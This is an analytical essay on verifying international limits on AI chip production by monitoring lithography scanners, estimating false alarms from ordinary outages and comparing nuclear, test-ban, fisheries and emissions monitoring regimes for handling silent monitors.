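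If the explanation is poor, or the silence continues, the next step is a visit. Inspectors could confirm that the scanner was still there and compare its own log with what the fab had declared for the missing days. Suppose this check would find undeclared passes at 80% of cheating fabs and, because of bookkeeping errors, at 1% of honest ones. Finding them would raise the chance of cheating from 8% to about 88%, and not finding them would lower it to about 2%. Any undeclared passes would be most of the evidence for a breach, while inspectors would have used the silence to choose which fab to visit and which days to check.

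Even at 88%, the inspectors should look for an innocent explanation before reporting a violation. The fab might have printed test wafers that it forgot to declare, or re-exposed a batch after a printing error. Counts from the etching machines, or the wafers themselves, could help settle this.

The fab might also refuse the visit. How much a refusal means depends on what the parties agreed beforehand. If inspectors could read every recipe, an honest fab would have good reason to keep them out, and its refusal would be almost as ambiguous as the lost signal. An honest fab would have much less reason to refuse if the parties had already settled which records inspectors may open and which parts of the fab they may enter. The agreement could then make refusal itself a breach, so the verifier would not have to prove that the fab had printed any undeclared wafers.

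## How many false alarms ordinary outages would cause

The number of false alarms from ordinary outages depends on how many scanners the verifier watches, how often their connections fail, how long each failure lasts and how long the verifier waits before it responds. There are no published outage rates for scanner links, so any estimate has to start from assumptions. Records of fab shutdowns and network faults help show which assumptions are reasonable.

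### Why honest scanners go quiet

The table lists the ordinary reasons a scanner stops reporting. An interruption is easier to recognise as innocent if it affects many scanners at once or if the fab announced it beforehand.

| Cause | Scanners affected | Could the fab give notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Network fault | One, or all that share a server | No |
| Cut cable | The whole fab, unless it has a second route | No |
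| Software update | One, or all if the update is to a shared server | Yes |
| Planned maintenance | Usually one | Yes |
| Power cut | Part or all of the fab | Rarely |
| Earthquake | Every fab in the region | No |
| Response to malware | Part or all of the fab, sometimes several fabs | No |
| Relocation of a machine | One | Yes |

The nearest thing to a published outage figure for scanners is the worldwide uptime of more than 97% that ASML advertises in *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di*, its product page for an immersion scanner. An average machine could then be down for up to 3% of the year, or about 263 hours. But this figure doesn't measure outages of the scanner's data link. A scanner under repair may keep sending data as long as its computer has power, and the link can fail while the scanner prints normally. ASML seems to publish no percentage for EUV machines, although *Message from our CFO, Roger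 Dassen* lists improving the availability of installed EUV machines among the company's research priorities for 2025.

The best measurements of network faults and cut cables come from outside the chip industry. *Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019) covers 18 months of failures on the network that links Facebook's data centres. It examines "edge nodes", which each join the network through at least three bundles of optical fibre, and counts a node as failed only when all its links are down. Curves fitted to the data imply that a typical node failed about six times a year and took about 13 hours to repair. The slowest tenth of nodes took about 70 hours or more. A fab's link to its vendor could well stay down longer, because the fab can keep working without it and has less reason to repair it quickly.

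Earthquakes can stop many fabs at once. After the 3 April 2024 earthquake in Taiwan, TSMC recovered more than 70% of its equipment within 10 hours and all of it before the end of the third day, according to the industry news service TrendForce. *Equipment in Taiwan fabs have been fully recovered after April 3 earthquake* (Singal, 2024) quotes a TSMC statement from 5 April that made an exception for some production lines in areas that shook harder. After a magnitude 6.4 earthquake on 21 January 2025, TSMC largely resumed normal production within two days, but TrendForce (2025) reported that the timetable for an older plant, Fab 14, was uncertain. Strong aftershocks continued through the Lunar New Year holiday (TSMC, 2025), so a single earthquake might interrupt a fab several times.

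Recovery times can also vary a lot within one region. On 28 July 2026, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake hit Kumamoto in southwestern Japan. According to Jiji Press' *Chip Plants in Quake-Hit Kumamoto Restarting Operations* (2026), the chipmaker Renesas reopened one plant the next day, TSMC's plant was back online after six days, and Sony expected to need up to a month to fully restore its image sensor factory. TSMC had said it needed extra time to adjust and calibrate its machines, TrendForce's *Kumamoto Fab Restart Update* (2026) reports. Sony's factory took three and a half months to recover from the earthquakes that hit the same area in 2016.

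These are recovery times for production, and data transmission may resume much sooner. TSMC's fabs did not lose power after either Taiwanese earthquake, so their scanners could in principle have kept reporting that they were idle, leaving no gap in the data for a verifier to explain.

Accidents and attacks can disrupt a fab for longer than most earthquakes do. An explosion at Intel's Fab 28 shut it for two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Deadly Intel Fab 28 explosion causes two-week shutdown*. The virus that reached TSMC's fabs in 2018 disrupted them for about three days. Smaller accidents may not interrupt production. After fires in gas rooms at its Cheongju campus in June 2026, the South Korean memory maker SK hynix said its production equipment was unaffected, Herald Business reports.

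The fault can also be at the vendor's end. An IT outage at ASML disrupted its facilities around the world, including its customer support departments, according to TweakTown's *EUV lithography machine leader ASML struck by IT outage*. ASML said it resolved the problem quickly. A longer outage could stop it from receiving data from any connected scanner.

### The formula and a worked example

If the verifier raises an alarm for every silence longer than its alarm threshold, the expected number of false alarms is

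false alarms per year = n × λ × P(outage longer than T)

where n is the number of scanners, λ is the number of innocent outages each scanner has in a year, and T is the threshold. The first two terms give the total number of outages, and the last gives the fraction that go on long enough to trigger an alarm.

That fraction depends on how outage lengths vary. A common simplification is to assume an exponential distribution, in which an outage is equally likely to end in the next hour no matter how long it has already lasted. If outages last m hours on average, the fraction longer than T hours is e^(−T/m).

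Take the 314 EUV scanners that ASML counts as operating, and suppose that each has 12 innocent outages a year. Suppose also that 95% of outages are short faults that last 4 hours on average, and 5% are serious ones that average 72 hours. Everything except the scanner count is an assumption. With a threshold of 24 hours:

- 314 × 12 = 3,768 outages a year, of which about 3,580 are short and 188 are long
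- short outages that pass 24 hours: 3,580 × e^(−24/4) ≈ 9
- long outages that pass 24 hours: 188 × e^(−24/72) ≈ 135
- total: about 144 false alarms a year

Long outages make up 5% of all outages but cause 94% of the alarms. With a one-week (168-hour) threshold, short outages almost never trigger an alarm, and long ones trigger 188 × e^(−168/72), or about 18, a year.

Under these assumptions, each scanner would be silent for about 89 hours a year, or 1% of the time. A silence longer than a day would occur in about 0.9% of the weeks that a scanner operates, close to the 1% used to calculate the likelihood ratio of 90 in the previous section.

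Real violations would be much rarer than false alarms. Suppose somebody secretly moves one EUV scanner to another site each decade, and this always triggers an alarm. The verifier would receive about 1,440 false alarms in that decade and one real one. With the one-week threshold, about 1 alarm in 180 would be real. In both cases, the chance that an alarm is real is far below the 8% chance of cheating after a lost signal in the earlier example, because that example started from a 1 in 1,000 chance that a particular fab was cheating. Here, one such move per decade among 314 scanners is a chance of about 1 in 164,000 for any given scanner in any given week.

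Whether 144 false alarms a year is too many depends on what each one triggers. A small office could handle that many, fewer than three a week, if it only had to ask the fab what had happened. But if each alarm meant a fab had to stop making AI chips, as a strict reading of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* might require, a fab with 16 EUV scanners would stop about every seven weeks on average.

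### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | False alarms a year, T = 24 hours | False alarms a year, T = 168 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 144 | 18 |
| 24 outages per scanner, not 12 | 288 | 37 |
| 10% of outages are long, not 5% | 278 | 37 |
| 2.5% of outages are long | 77 | 9 |
| Short outages average 8 hours, not 4 | 313 | 18 |
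| Long outages average 144 hours, not 72 | 168 | 59 |
| Long outages average 36 hours | 106 | 2 |
| 5,000 scanners, not 314 | 2,291 | 291 |

Doubling either the number of scanners covered or the number of outages per scanner doubles the number of false alarms. ASML's customers have more than 5,000 of its lithography machines, and an agreement that covered all of them with a 24-hour threshold would generate more than six false alarms a day.

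The effect of average outage length depends on the threshold. At 24 hours, the main risk is that short faults become a little longer. If they averaged 8 hours, 5% of them would last more than a day, up from 0.25%, and they are so common that total alarms would more than double. At 168 hours, the length of short faults hardly matters, but doubling the average length of long ones triples the alarms.

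The Facebook figures are a useful alternative to the assumed ones. If each scanner has six outages a year, 90% of them averaging 13 hours and 10% averaging 70 hours, the formula gives about 400 false alarms a year at a 24-hour threshold and 17 at a 168-hour threshold. This applies the Facebook figures to scanners only roughly, because it treats differences between edge nodes as if they were differences between outages. There are half as many outages as in the original example, but almost three times as many alarms at the shorter threshold and almost exactly the same number at the longer one.

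The one-week estimate is still less certain than that agreement suggests, because both calculations assume that outage lengths follow an exponential distribution, and disasters can cause far longer outages than it predicts. If outages averaged 72 hours and followed that distribution, one as long as Sony's recovery from the 2016 earthquakes would practically never happen. If fires, floods and earthquakes disconnect a few fabs for weeks or months, a long threshold will prevent fewer false alarms than the formula predicts. A baseline period would have to be long to reveal this, because the longest outages are the rarest.

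TSMC's past experience might also overstate future outages. According to its 2024 annual report, TSMC is improving how it anchors machines and isolates them from shaking, and is building these improvements into new fabs. Sony's quicker recovery in 2026 also suggests that future outages may be shorter.

### How long to wait

The alarm threshold must be at least as long as the interval between reports, or every late file would raise an alarm. If EUV scanners communicate with ASML continuously, as Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* reports, a verifier with access to the data could choose almost any threshold.

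A longer threshold lets a scanner do more work unobserved before the alarm. A fast immersion scanner processes 295 wafers an hour, according to ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:2050i*, so it could make up to 7,080 passes in 24 hours if it ran at full speed without a break. ASML's *DUV lithography systems* puts the proven daily output of the company's latest immersion machines at more than 6,000 wafers.

EUV scanners are slower. ASML's *Strategic report*, in its 2025 annual report, gives 230 wafers an hour for the NXE:3800E and 160 for the model before it. At those rates, they could make 5,520 and 3,840 passes a day.

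The earlier estimate for Huawei's chips assumed about 100 passes per wafer and 12 working dies from each wafer. On those figures, 7,080 passes are enough for about 71 wafers, or 850 dies. Waiting a week would raise that to about 5,900 dies, which is 0.4% of the 1.6 million that Huawei reportedly aims to make in 2026. A verifier of a production limit could therefore wait a week for one scanner. But if 30 scanners went silent together for a week, they could print about 178,000 dies, or 11% of the target. To account for this, the verifier could shorten the threshold as more of a fab's scanners go silent.

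A diverted scanner cannot print anything until its new owner has installed and calibrated it, so a week's delay in the alarm would allow little chip production. But the verifier could lose its best chance to stop the machine leaving the country. Dismantling and packing 180 tonnes of delicate equipment presumably takes more than a day, so an alarm after 24 hours would probably leave time to intervene, while an alarm after a week might not.

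The verifier could use both thresholds, sending the fab a question after 24 hours and an inspector after 168. Under the starting assumptions, that would mean about 144 questions and 18 visits a year. Waiting longer before sending the question would reduce the number of questions, but slowly, because once the short faults have ended, the number of remaining alarms halves only about every 50 hours.

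### A cap on total silence

A fab could easily evade an alarm triggered only by the length of each silence. If it disconnected a scanner for 20 hours every week, no silence would reach 24 hours and the alarm would never go off, but the scanner would be unobserved for 1,040 hours a year, or 12% of the time. At 295 wafers an hour, it could make about 307,000 passes in that time. Thirty scanners on this schedule could print about 1.1 million of Huawei's dies in a year, more than two-thirds of the 2026 target. A fab could also repeatedly disconnect each scanner for 23 hours and reconnect it for one, which would leave it unobserved for 96% of the year.

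The agreement would therefore need a cap on each scanner's total silent time, like the monthly downtime allowance in the previous section. The cap would add some false alarms, because a scanner whose operator is complying could still exceed it after several ordinary faults in one month. The next table gives the numbers under the starting assumptions, with each month counted separately.

| Limit | False alarms a year if the limit applies to each silence | False alarms a year if it applies to the month's total | Share of a 30-day month a cheat could hide under the monthly total |
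|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 144 | 177 | 3% |
| 72 hours | 69 | 73 | 10% |
| 168 hours | 18 | 20 | 23% |

Applying a 24-hour limit to the month's total silence, rather than to each silence, would add only about 33 false alarms a year, because an honest scanner is silent for only about seven hours in an average month. The share of time that a cheat could hide would fall from 96% to about 3%. If outages were longer or more common than the example assumes, more honest scanners would exceed the limit, so the verifier should set it only once it has a baseline for ordinary outages.

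The cap should cover the most recent 30 days. If the count restarted on the first of each month, a fab could keep a scanner silent for the last 24 hours of one month and the first 24 hours of the next. Counting over the most recent 30 days would prevent this but cause a few more false alarms. The cap should apply to each fab as well as each scanner, because otherwise a fab with 30 scanners could take a different one offline each day without exceeding any individual limit.

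Even if a scanner could be silent for only 24 hours a month, it could make 7,080 unreported passes in that time, so the verifier would still have to read its log for those hours. The verifier could also visit a few fabs at random to compare the log with the machine.

### Counting a fab-wide fault once

The formula gives the correct average number of alarms even if scanners fail together, but it doesn't show that those alarms would arrive in clusters. If 16 scanners share a remote-access server and the server fails for two days, the verifier receives 16 alarms with one cause, and investigating each one separately would waste time.

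Grouping the alarms by fab could make the workload much smaller. Suppose the 314 EUV scanners are spread evenly over 20 fabs and every long outage affects a whole fab. Each scanner has 0.6 long outages a year under the starting assumptions, so the 20 fabs have 12, and about 9 of those last longer than a day. If the short outages are still independent, they cause another 9 alarms. The verifier would then have about 18 incidents a year to look into instead of 144. The real number is probably between the two, because some long outages affect only one scanner.

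Faults at the vendor would need the same treatment. If ASML's systems went down for more than a day, a verifier that depended on them could receive 314 alarms at once, more than twice the expected total for a normal year. If the verifier received some of the data directly, it could check whether the fabs were still sending.

If the verifier treats a fab-wide outage as one incident, a fab could remove a scanner during an outage, or cause an outage to hide the removal. The verifier should therefore ask for a single explanation of the outage, but close the incident only after every scanner has reported again and supplied its log. If fifteen of sixteen scanners came back, the missing one would become a separate case.

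The verifier could confirm an earthquake from seismic records, because nobody could fake the shaking. It could also compare the affected fabs with one another. After the Kumamoto earthquake, one plant reopened the next day and another took six days to recover, which was unremarkable. If most fabs in an area reconnected within a week and one stayed disconnected for two months, the earthquake would be a weaker excuse. The verifier would still have to allow for damage, and older buildings would probably take longest to recover.

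### Notice of planned work

Fabs know about much of their downtime in advance because they schedule software updates and major maintenance, and they cannot legitimately move an EUV scanner without arranging it with ASML. If a fab tells the verifier when a scanner will stop reporting and when it should resume, the verifier needs to raise an alarm only if reporting stops early or resumes late.

If half of the long outages in the worked example were planned, announcing them in advance would remove about 67 of the 144 false alarms. It could also remove most of the extra alarms from a monthly cap, if the cap did not count announced hours. Some maintenance is harder to announce early. ASML offers a scheduler for the NXT:1980Di that fits routine work into idle time, so a fab might know about that work only a few hours ahead. The rules would have to allow short notice for short jobs and require longer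 notice before a machine stopped reporting for days.

The verifier could check many of these notices against the vendor's records. If a fab announced two days of maintenance by ASML, ASML should have a matching service order. This would not work for jobs the fab's own staff did, or in Chinese fabs if export controls had ended ASML's service there.

Advance notice would also let a cheat schedule silence without arousing suspicion, so announced hours would need their own limit. That limit could not be very tight. If an immersion scanner were down for the full 3% of the year that ASML's uptime figure allows, and sent no data during that time, it would be silent for about 22 hours a month, not counting unexpected failures. A better rule would require scanners to keep reporting during maintenance wherever possible, and allow announced silence only for work that cuts the power or the network.

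Unannounced inspections could discourage fabs from misusing the announced silences that remained. If inspectors visited a random 10% of announced silences, and a visit always revealed a scanner that was secretly printing, a fab that misused one silence every month would have a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of being caught within a year. Inspectors would have to reach the scanner before the silence ended, so for a job of a few hours they would need to be based nearby.

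## How other monitoring regimes treat a monitor that goes quiet

For decades, inspectors and regulators in other fields have dealt with monitors that stop reporting. Nuclear inspectors lose camera footage, seismic stations lose power, fishing vessels' tracking units fail at sea, and the gas analysers in power-plant chimneys break down. The fields differ most in whether the monitoring body or the monitored party has to make up for the missing data.

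### Nuclear cameras in Iran

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, tries to maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record that lets an inspector account for a facility's whole history. Cameras and seals extend the record between visits. After a break, inspectors can count what is in the facility, but they can't tell from the count what left while nobody was watching. How quickly the agency needs to notice a loss depends on the material. For highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, it aims to detect a diversion within a month.

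Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six world powers added cameras and other equipment beyond what its basic safeguards agreement with the IAEA requires. On 23 February 2021, Iran stopped applying the extra measures. Under a temporary understanding that IAEA (2022) describes, the equipment kept running and Iran stored the data under seal. The cameras recorded for almost 16 months, but the agency could not see the footage. It hoped to use the recordings to recover continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to the deal.

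The IAEA lost some of its footage after what Iran called an Israeli sabotage attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj in June 2021. It found one of its cameras from the site destroyed and another badly damaged, iNFOnews reports. The IAEA later concluded that, because of lost data, it could not recover full continuity of knowledge of Iran's production of two centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows. At best, it could check whether Iran's future declarations were consistent with the information it still had.

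In June 2022 Iran had the extra monitoring equipment removed, including 27 cameras. About 40 other cameras stayed because Iran's basic safeguards agreement covers them (World Nuclear News, *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*). Inspectors stored cameras from three sites, with their recordings, at those sites under IAEA seal (Murphy 2022). *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*, from The Iran Primer, reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the agency would lose continuity of knowledge in three or four weeks. That September he said that even if Iran returned to the nuclear deal, the agency would have to establish how complete and accurate the recordings were. He expected "considerable challenges" after that in confirming Iran's stock of centrifuges and heavy water (The Jewish Press 2022).

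The binding part of the system broke down in 2025. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. In November the agency told its member states that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the nuclear material at the bombed sites. Inspectors had not seen Iran's uranium enriched to 60% for five months. The agency's last estimate of that stock was about 440 kilograms.

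The agency knew the silence of 2021 and 2022 was deliberate because Iran announced it, but this did little to show whether Iran was hiding centrifuges. Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said the cameras were no longer necessary because the other parties had broken their commitments, and a government might cut the data for that reason whether or not it had anything to hide. A party to a chip agreement could likewise disconnect its fabs to put pressure on the others, and even a plainly intentional cut would then be weak evidence of overproduction.

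After a gap as long as Iran's, inspectors could account for scanners more easily than for centrifuges, because scanners are huge and few, and they carry serial numbers. Chips would be harder to account for because, like centrifuge rotor tubes, they are small and easy to move. The scanner in the earlier illustration could make 180 finished wafers a day when the agreement allowed 100. Over the 472 days between 21 February 2021 and 8 June 2022, it could have made nearly 38,000 more wafers than allowed, and counting scanners afterwards would not reveal them.

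### Stations that listen for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify it have done so, but its monitoring network already operates. The network had 293 certified stations at the end of 2025, according to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of CTBTO, the organisation that runs it. That is close to the 314 EUV scanners that ASML counts as operating.

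The network's standard is that every seismic, hydroacoustic (underwater sound) and infrasound (very low-pitched sound) station should deliver data at least 98% of the time, which allows about seven days of silence a year. CTBTO (2015) gives a range of 95% to 98% for all station types, so the lower figure presumably applies to stations that sample the air for radioactive material. CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) gives each type's availability in 2024, which the last column converts into days.

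| Station type | Availability in 2024 | Average days lost per station |
|---|---|---|
| Infrasound | 97.54% | 9 |
| Radioactive particles | 95.53% | 16 |
| Primary seismic | 87.82% | 45 |
| Radioactive noble gases | 87.32% | 46 |
| Hydroacoustic | 84.52% | 57 |
| Auxiliary seismic | 84.14% | 58 |

The averages combine good stations with very bad ones. Sid Ahmed found in *Downtime Statistics and Failure Analysis of International Monitoring System* that about 73% of primary seismic stations met the 98% standard, a share that had been stable since 2013. If that share still held in 2024, the other 27% must have delivered data only 55 to 60% of the time on average for the overall average to be 87.82%.

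Most of the lost data at these stations comes from a few long interruptions. Sid Ahmed attributes the largest losses to problems in the host country, which are rare but often take long discussions to resolve. Equipment faults are much more common, but each causes little data loss at the primary seismic stations. The scanner estimate had the same pattern, but its long outages were serious technical faults. In the test-ban network, many of the long outages are political or administrative, and those would be the hardest for a verifier to tell from obstruction.

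These figures also suggest that the scanner estimate was optimistic about how long outages last. Sid Ahmed's team reviews about 1,000 problem reports a year that may relate to lost data. The network has about 220 stations of the types the study covers, so each station averages between four and five reports a year, fewer than the 12 outages assumed for each scanner. But those stations lost an average of about 43 days each in 2024, or more than nine days per report. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different years. Fabs also have far better power supplies and more staff than a station in Antarctica. Still, the estimate assumed scanners would be silent 1% of the time, and even the infrasound stations did worse than that. If honest scanners went silent in 12% of weeks, the likelihood ratio of 90 in the earlier example would fall to 7.5.

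The communications network that carries the data has a separate target of 99.5%. It achieved 96.6% in 2025, which CTBTO attributes largely to long power cuts and maintenance at certain stations. Without those stations, the figure was 99.60%, so the satellite and internet links themselves failed for only a day or two in the year, and most of the downtime began at the stations. If scanner links behaved the same way, a verifier would learn more by asking about the fab's power and servers than about its connection to the vendor.

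When a station stops sending data, CTBTO treats it as something to repair. In 2025 it supported maintenance or technical work at more than 130 stations and made 18 urgent purchases for stations that had stopped working or were about to. The host state does not have to explain the outage or pay a penalty, but it must pay to run any auxiliary seismic stations on its territory. Some developing countries struggle to do this, and auxiliary seismic stations have the lowest availability in the table.

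The CTBTO can be this patient because its stations overlap. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth in every direction, so several stations can record it. The network has located all six of North Korea's nuclear tests, and the uncertainty in location shrank from about 800 square kilometres to about 100 as the network gained stations, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Seismologists Are at the Heart of the Next 30 Years*. Suppose six stations are in range of a test, any three can locate it, and each works 88% of the time. If they fail independently, at least three will be working 99.7% of the time.

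The CTBTO can also estimate how much a silent station matters by using threshold monitoring, which assesses how small an event the network could detect at a given time. Taylor and Kvaerna were already reporting daily results from this technique in the 1990s (*Global Seismic Threshold Monitoring*, 1999). The verifier can then state how large an explosion it might have missed during an outage, without making any claim about the host's motives.

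### Five quiet stations in Russia

Overlap failed in August 2019. On 8 August an explosion at a Russian missile-testing site near Nyonoksa released radioactive material. Two days later the two nearest air-sampling stations went offline, just before the particles would probably have reached them, The Moscow Times (2019) reported from a simulation that CTBTO's head had posted. Russian officials told CTBTO that the stations had communication and network problems. In all, five Russian stations stopped sending data, according to Bushuev and Lasica (2019), in *What is Russia hiding after radioactive blast?*

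According to Pollack's *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (2019), the physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to go quiet independently within days of each other. As a rough estimate from the 2024 figures, if each particle station is independently silent 4.47% of the time, the chance that five particular stations are all silent at a given moment is 0.0447⁵, or about 1 in 5.6 million. A fault in a network that all five shared would be much more likely than five unrelated faults. The timing is better evidence that somebody switched the stations off, since the two nearest fell silent just before the plume arrived.

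Even a deliberate shutdown would not have shown that Russia had tested a nuclear weapon. Researchers concluded that the explosion was probably an accident with a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Pollack suggests that Russia may have wanted to avoid alarm at home, or to keep outsiders from working out the engine's design. The second motive resembles a chipmaker's wish to protect its process, and it would produce the same silence as a secret test.

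The CTBTO had no way to force an answer, since on-site inspections can't begin until the treaty is in force. Sergei Ryabkov, a senior Russian diplomat, said that sending the data was voluntary (University of Vienna, 2019). By 19 August two of the stations, Peleduy and Bilibino, were working again and sending the data they had missed. According to the same account of the simulated plume, it would not have reached a station outside Russia until about 18 August, when it got to Mongolia. For the first ten days, every monitor that could have substituted for one that went silent was under the same government. Several monitors inside one fab would have the same weakness.

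### Fishing vessels

EU fishing vessels longer than 12 metres must carry a device that automatically reports their position to their own government. It must report at least every two hours, or every 30 minutes from July 2027, according to the European Union's *EU Report on the implementation of IATTC Resolution C-23-11* (2025). The rules for a device that stops reporting are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1766* (2025), which has applied since 10 January 2026:

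- The master (the vessel's captain) must send the position by some other means at least every four hours.
- A master who fails to do so must send the data immediately or return to port.
- If the national monitoring centre receives nothing for 12 hours in a row, it must contact the master or the vessel's operator.
- If this happens more than three times in a calendar year, the government must check the device thoroughly and investigate whether anyone has tampered with it.
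- A vessel in port may not leave until the device works, unless the authorities let it sail for a repair or, exceptionally, because the repair is late.

Foreign vessels in EU waters must also report every four hours when their device fails, and must leave those waters if they don't report. These duties apply without anyone having to decide why the device went silent. The government looks for tampering only after repeated silences, so a master with one broken device has to report manually but is not accused of tampering. Manual reports are the weak point because they come from the person with a reason to lie, so the monitoring centre must distinguish manual positions from automatic ones in its database.

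A rule of this kind would be manageable for scanners. Under the scanner estimate's starting assumptions, each scanner would have about 1.1 silences longer than 12 hours a year, or about 338 enquiries across 314 scanners. If silences occur independently, 2.4% of scanners would have more than three in a year, leading to seven or eight tampering checks. Faults cluster, so the actual number of checks would be higher.

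The best figures on ships that deliberately stop transmitting concern a different device, the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's position to prevent collisions and can be picked up by anyone with a receiver. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) examined 3.7 billion AIS messages from fishing vessels between 2017 and 2019 to find out which gaps in transmission were intentional.

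They first removed gaps that could easily have a technical cause, excluding any that lasted less than 12 hours, began within 50 nautical miles of shore or occurred where satellites receive ships' signals poorly. They then kept a gap only if satellites had received at least 14 positions from the vessel in the 12 hours before it, since a signal that has been coming in well and then stops for half a day is unlikely to have faded. They tested this rule on gaps they had labelled using data from another satellite company. It wrongly flagged 3.72% of the technical gaps, and 86% of the gaps it flagged were intentional.

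The rule found 55,368 suspected cases of intentional disabling by 5,269 vessels. These cases hid between 3.2% and 6% of the fleet's activity, depending on how the researchers counted gaps longer than two weeks. If the test set was representative, about 7,750 of the cases had technical causes. The researchers chose a rule that limited false accusations, and the scores they report imply that it missed roughly half of the intentional gaps.

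Switching off AIS is often legal, and Welch and colleagues found several reasons for it. Vessels switched it off most often near refrigerated cargo ships, which can take on illegal catch at sea, and near the edges of other countries' waters. One trawler, the *Oyang 77*, switched it off nine times beside Argentine waters before the coast guard caught it fishing there illegally. But tuna vessels also switched it off near pirates, and trawlers did so over rich fishing grounds, probably to hide the grounds from competitors.

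The trawlers off Alaska are the most useful comparison for a fab. The US government tracks them through a separate system that competitors can't read and the trawlers aren't allowed to switch off, so they can hide from rivals without hiding from the regulator. Similarly, if a fab could report to the verifier over a channel the vendor couldn't read, it would have one less innocent reason to go silent, and a lost signal would be stronger evidence of cheating.

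The study's method would be harder to transfer to scanners. A verifier could check whether a scanner's connection had been healthy just before it failed, and whether other scanners on the same server had stayed up. But Welch and colleagues could test their rule only because they had examples of gaps known to be intentional, and nobody has such examples of scanners disconnected by cheats. A fab can also fake a shared fault, whereas a fishing vessel can't interfere with the reception of every ship around it.

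### Power-plant chimneys

Many American power plants must measure their chimney emissions every hour. Under the US programme to reduce acid rain, a plant must hold an allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits, so each hour's reading affects how many allowances it needs. When an analyser fails, the operator fills in the missing hours using a formula in the Code of Federal Regulations section *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. The formula becomes harsher as the monitor's data availability, the share of hours with valid data, falls.

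| Monitor's availability | Value used for a short gap | Value used for a longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours just before and after | The 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours just before and after | The 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the before-and-after average if higher |
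| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Below 80% | The highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | The same |

Suppose a plant's concentration is usually 100 parts per million, with a 90th percentile of 130, a 95th percentile of 140, a recent maximum of 180 and a potential maximum of 800. For a two-day gap, the operator would have to report 30% more than its usual emissions if the monitor were highly reliable, and 40% or 80% more as availability fell through the next two bands. If availability were below 80%, it would have to report eight times its usual emissions.

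The regulator does not have to find out whether the operator broke the analyser on purpose, because the operator pays either way. The operator can avoid paying by keeping the equipment in good order. A plant with pollution controls can reduce the cost by demonstrating that the controls were working properly during the gap, which allows it to use a lower substitute value. It doesn't have to substitute any data if a certified backup monitor was running, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013).

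The regulation contains no statistics on how often analysers fail, so its thresholds show how much downtime the government tolerates, not how much occurs. Its mildest band also leaves a loophole. An operator with a good record that knew its pollution controls were about to fail could switch off the analyser for 20 hours and fill the gap with the average of the clean hours on either side. This would be illegal, but under the formula the plant would report lower emissions than it produced. To remove this incentive, the assumed value has to be at least as bad as anything the operator could do while unobserved.

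### Who bears the cost of a gap

The four systems place the burden very differently.

| System | Response to a gap | Known extent of gaps | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA in Iran | Inspectors try to rebuild the record | Nearly 16 months without access to recordings, then no recordings from the removed cameras | Mostly the agency |
| Test-ban network | Technicians repair the station | 2.5% to 16% of the time in 2024, by station type | CTBTO, or the host for auxiliary stations |
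| EU fishing vessels | Manual reports, then port and a tampering check | Not stated in the rules; for AIS, 3.2% to 6% of activity hidden by suspected disabling | The master and vessel owner |
| US power plants | Unfavourable values fill the missing hours | Not stated in the rules | The operator |

The IAEA and CTBTO deal with sovereign states, and they bear most of the burden when a monitor goes quiet. Fisheries authorities and the US government can put that burden on the monitored party because they control something it needs, such as permission to leave port. A chip agreement would be between states but would monitor companies, so it could work more like the domestic systems if each government agreed in advance to enforce the rules on its own fabs. Iran's case shows the risk of relying on such commitments. The 27 cameras Iran had removed were extras that it regarded as conditional on the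 other parties' behaviour, which is another reason to make reporting a condition of making AI chips.

### An unfavourable count for silent hours

The power-plant principle suits a limit on chip production well, because a scanner has a physical maximum speed. The verifier could fill each gap with

assumed passes = silent hours × maximum passes per hour

If the scanner in the earlier illustration went silent for a day, the verifier would count 3,600 passes, or 180 wafers, against the fab's limit of 3,000 wafers a month. An honest fab working steadily at the limit would have made 2,000 passes that day, so it would lose 80 wafers of permitted output. A fab that disconnected the scanner to print 180 wafers in secret would gain nothing, since the verifier would count all 180 anyway. The 540 wafers that a fab could hide under a simple downtime allowance would also count against its limit.

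The verifier has to make assumptions unfavourable to the fab at every step. If it converted passes into wafers using the fab's declared figure of 30 passes per wafer when the true figure was 20, it would count 120 wafers for the silent day instead of 180. It should therefore use the lowest technically plausible number of passes per wafer. It should also use the scanner's highest achievable speed rather than its recent average, which a fab could lower in advance by running slowly.

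When a gas analyser on a chimney breaks, the true reading is lost, but a scanner usually keeps logging its work while its outside connection is down, as the two Russian stations still had data to send after their gap. The assumed count could therefore be provisional. The fab would get back the permitted output it had lost once the verifier had checked the log. This would give the fab a reason to preserve the log and hand it over quickly.

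The rule would scale better than individual investigations. The CTBTO runs a network of about 300 stations with 340 staff and a 2025 budget of about $139 million, though that also pays for analysing the data and preparing inspections. A verifier of the same size could investigate each time one of 314 EUV scanners stopped reporting. If it had to monitor more than 5,000 scanners of all kinds, an automatic charge for missing hours would free its staff to investigate the cases that looked odd.

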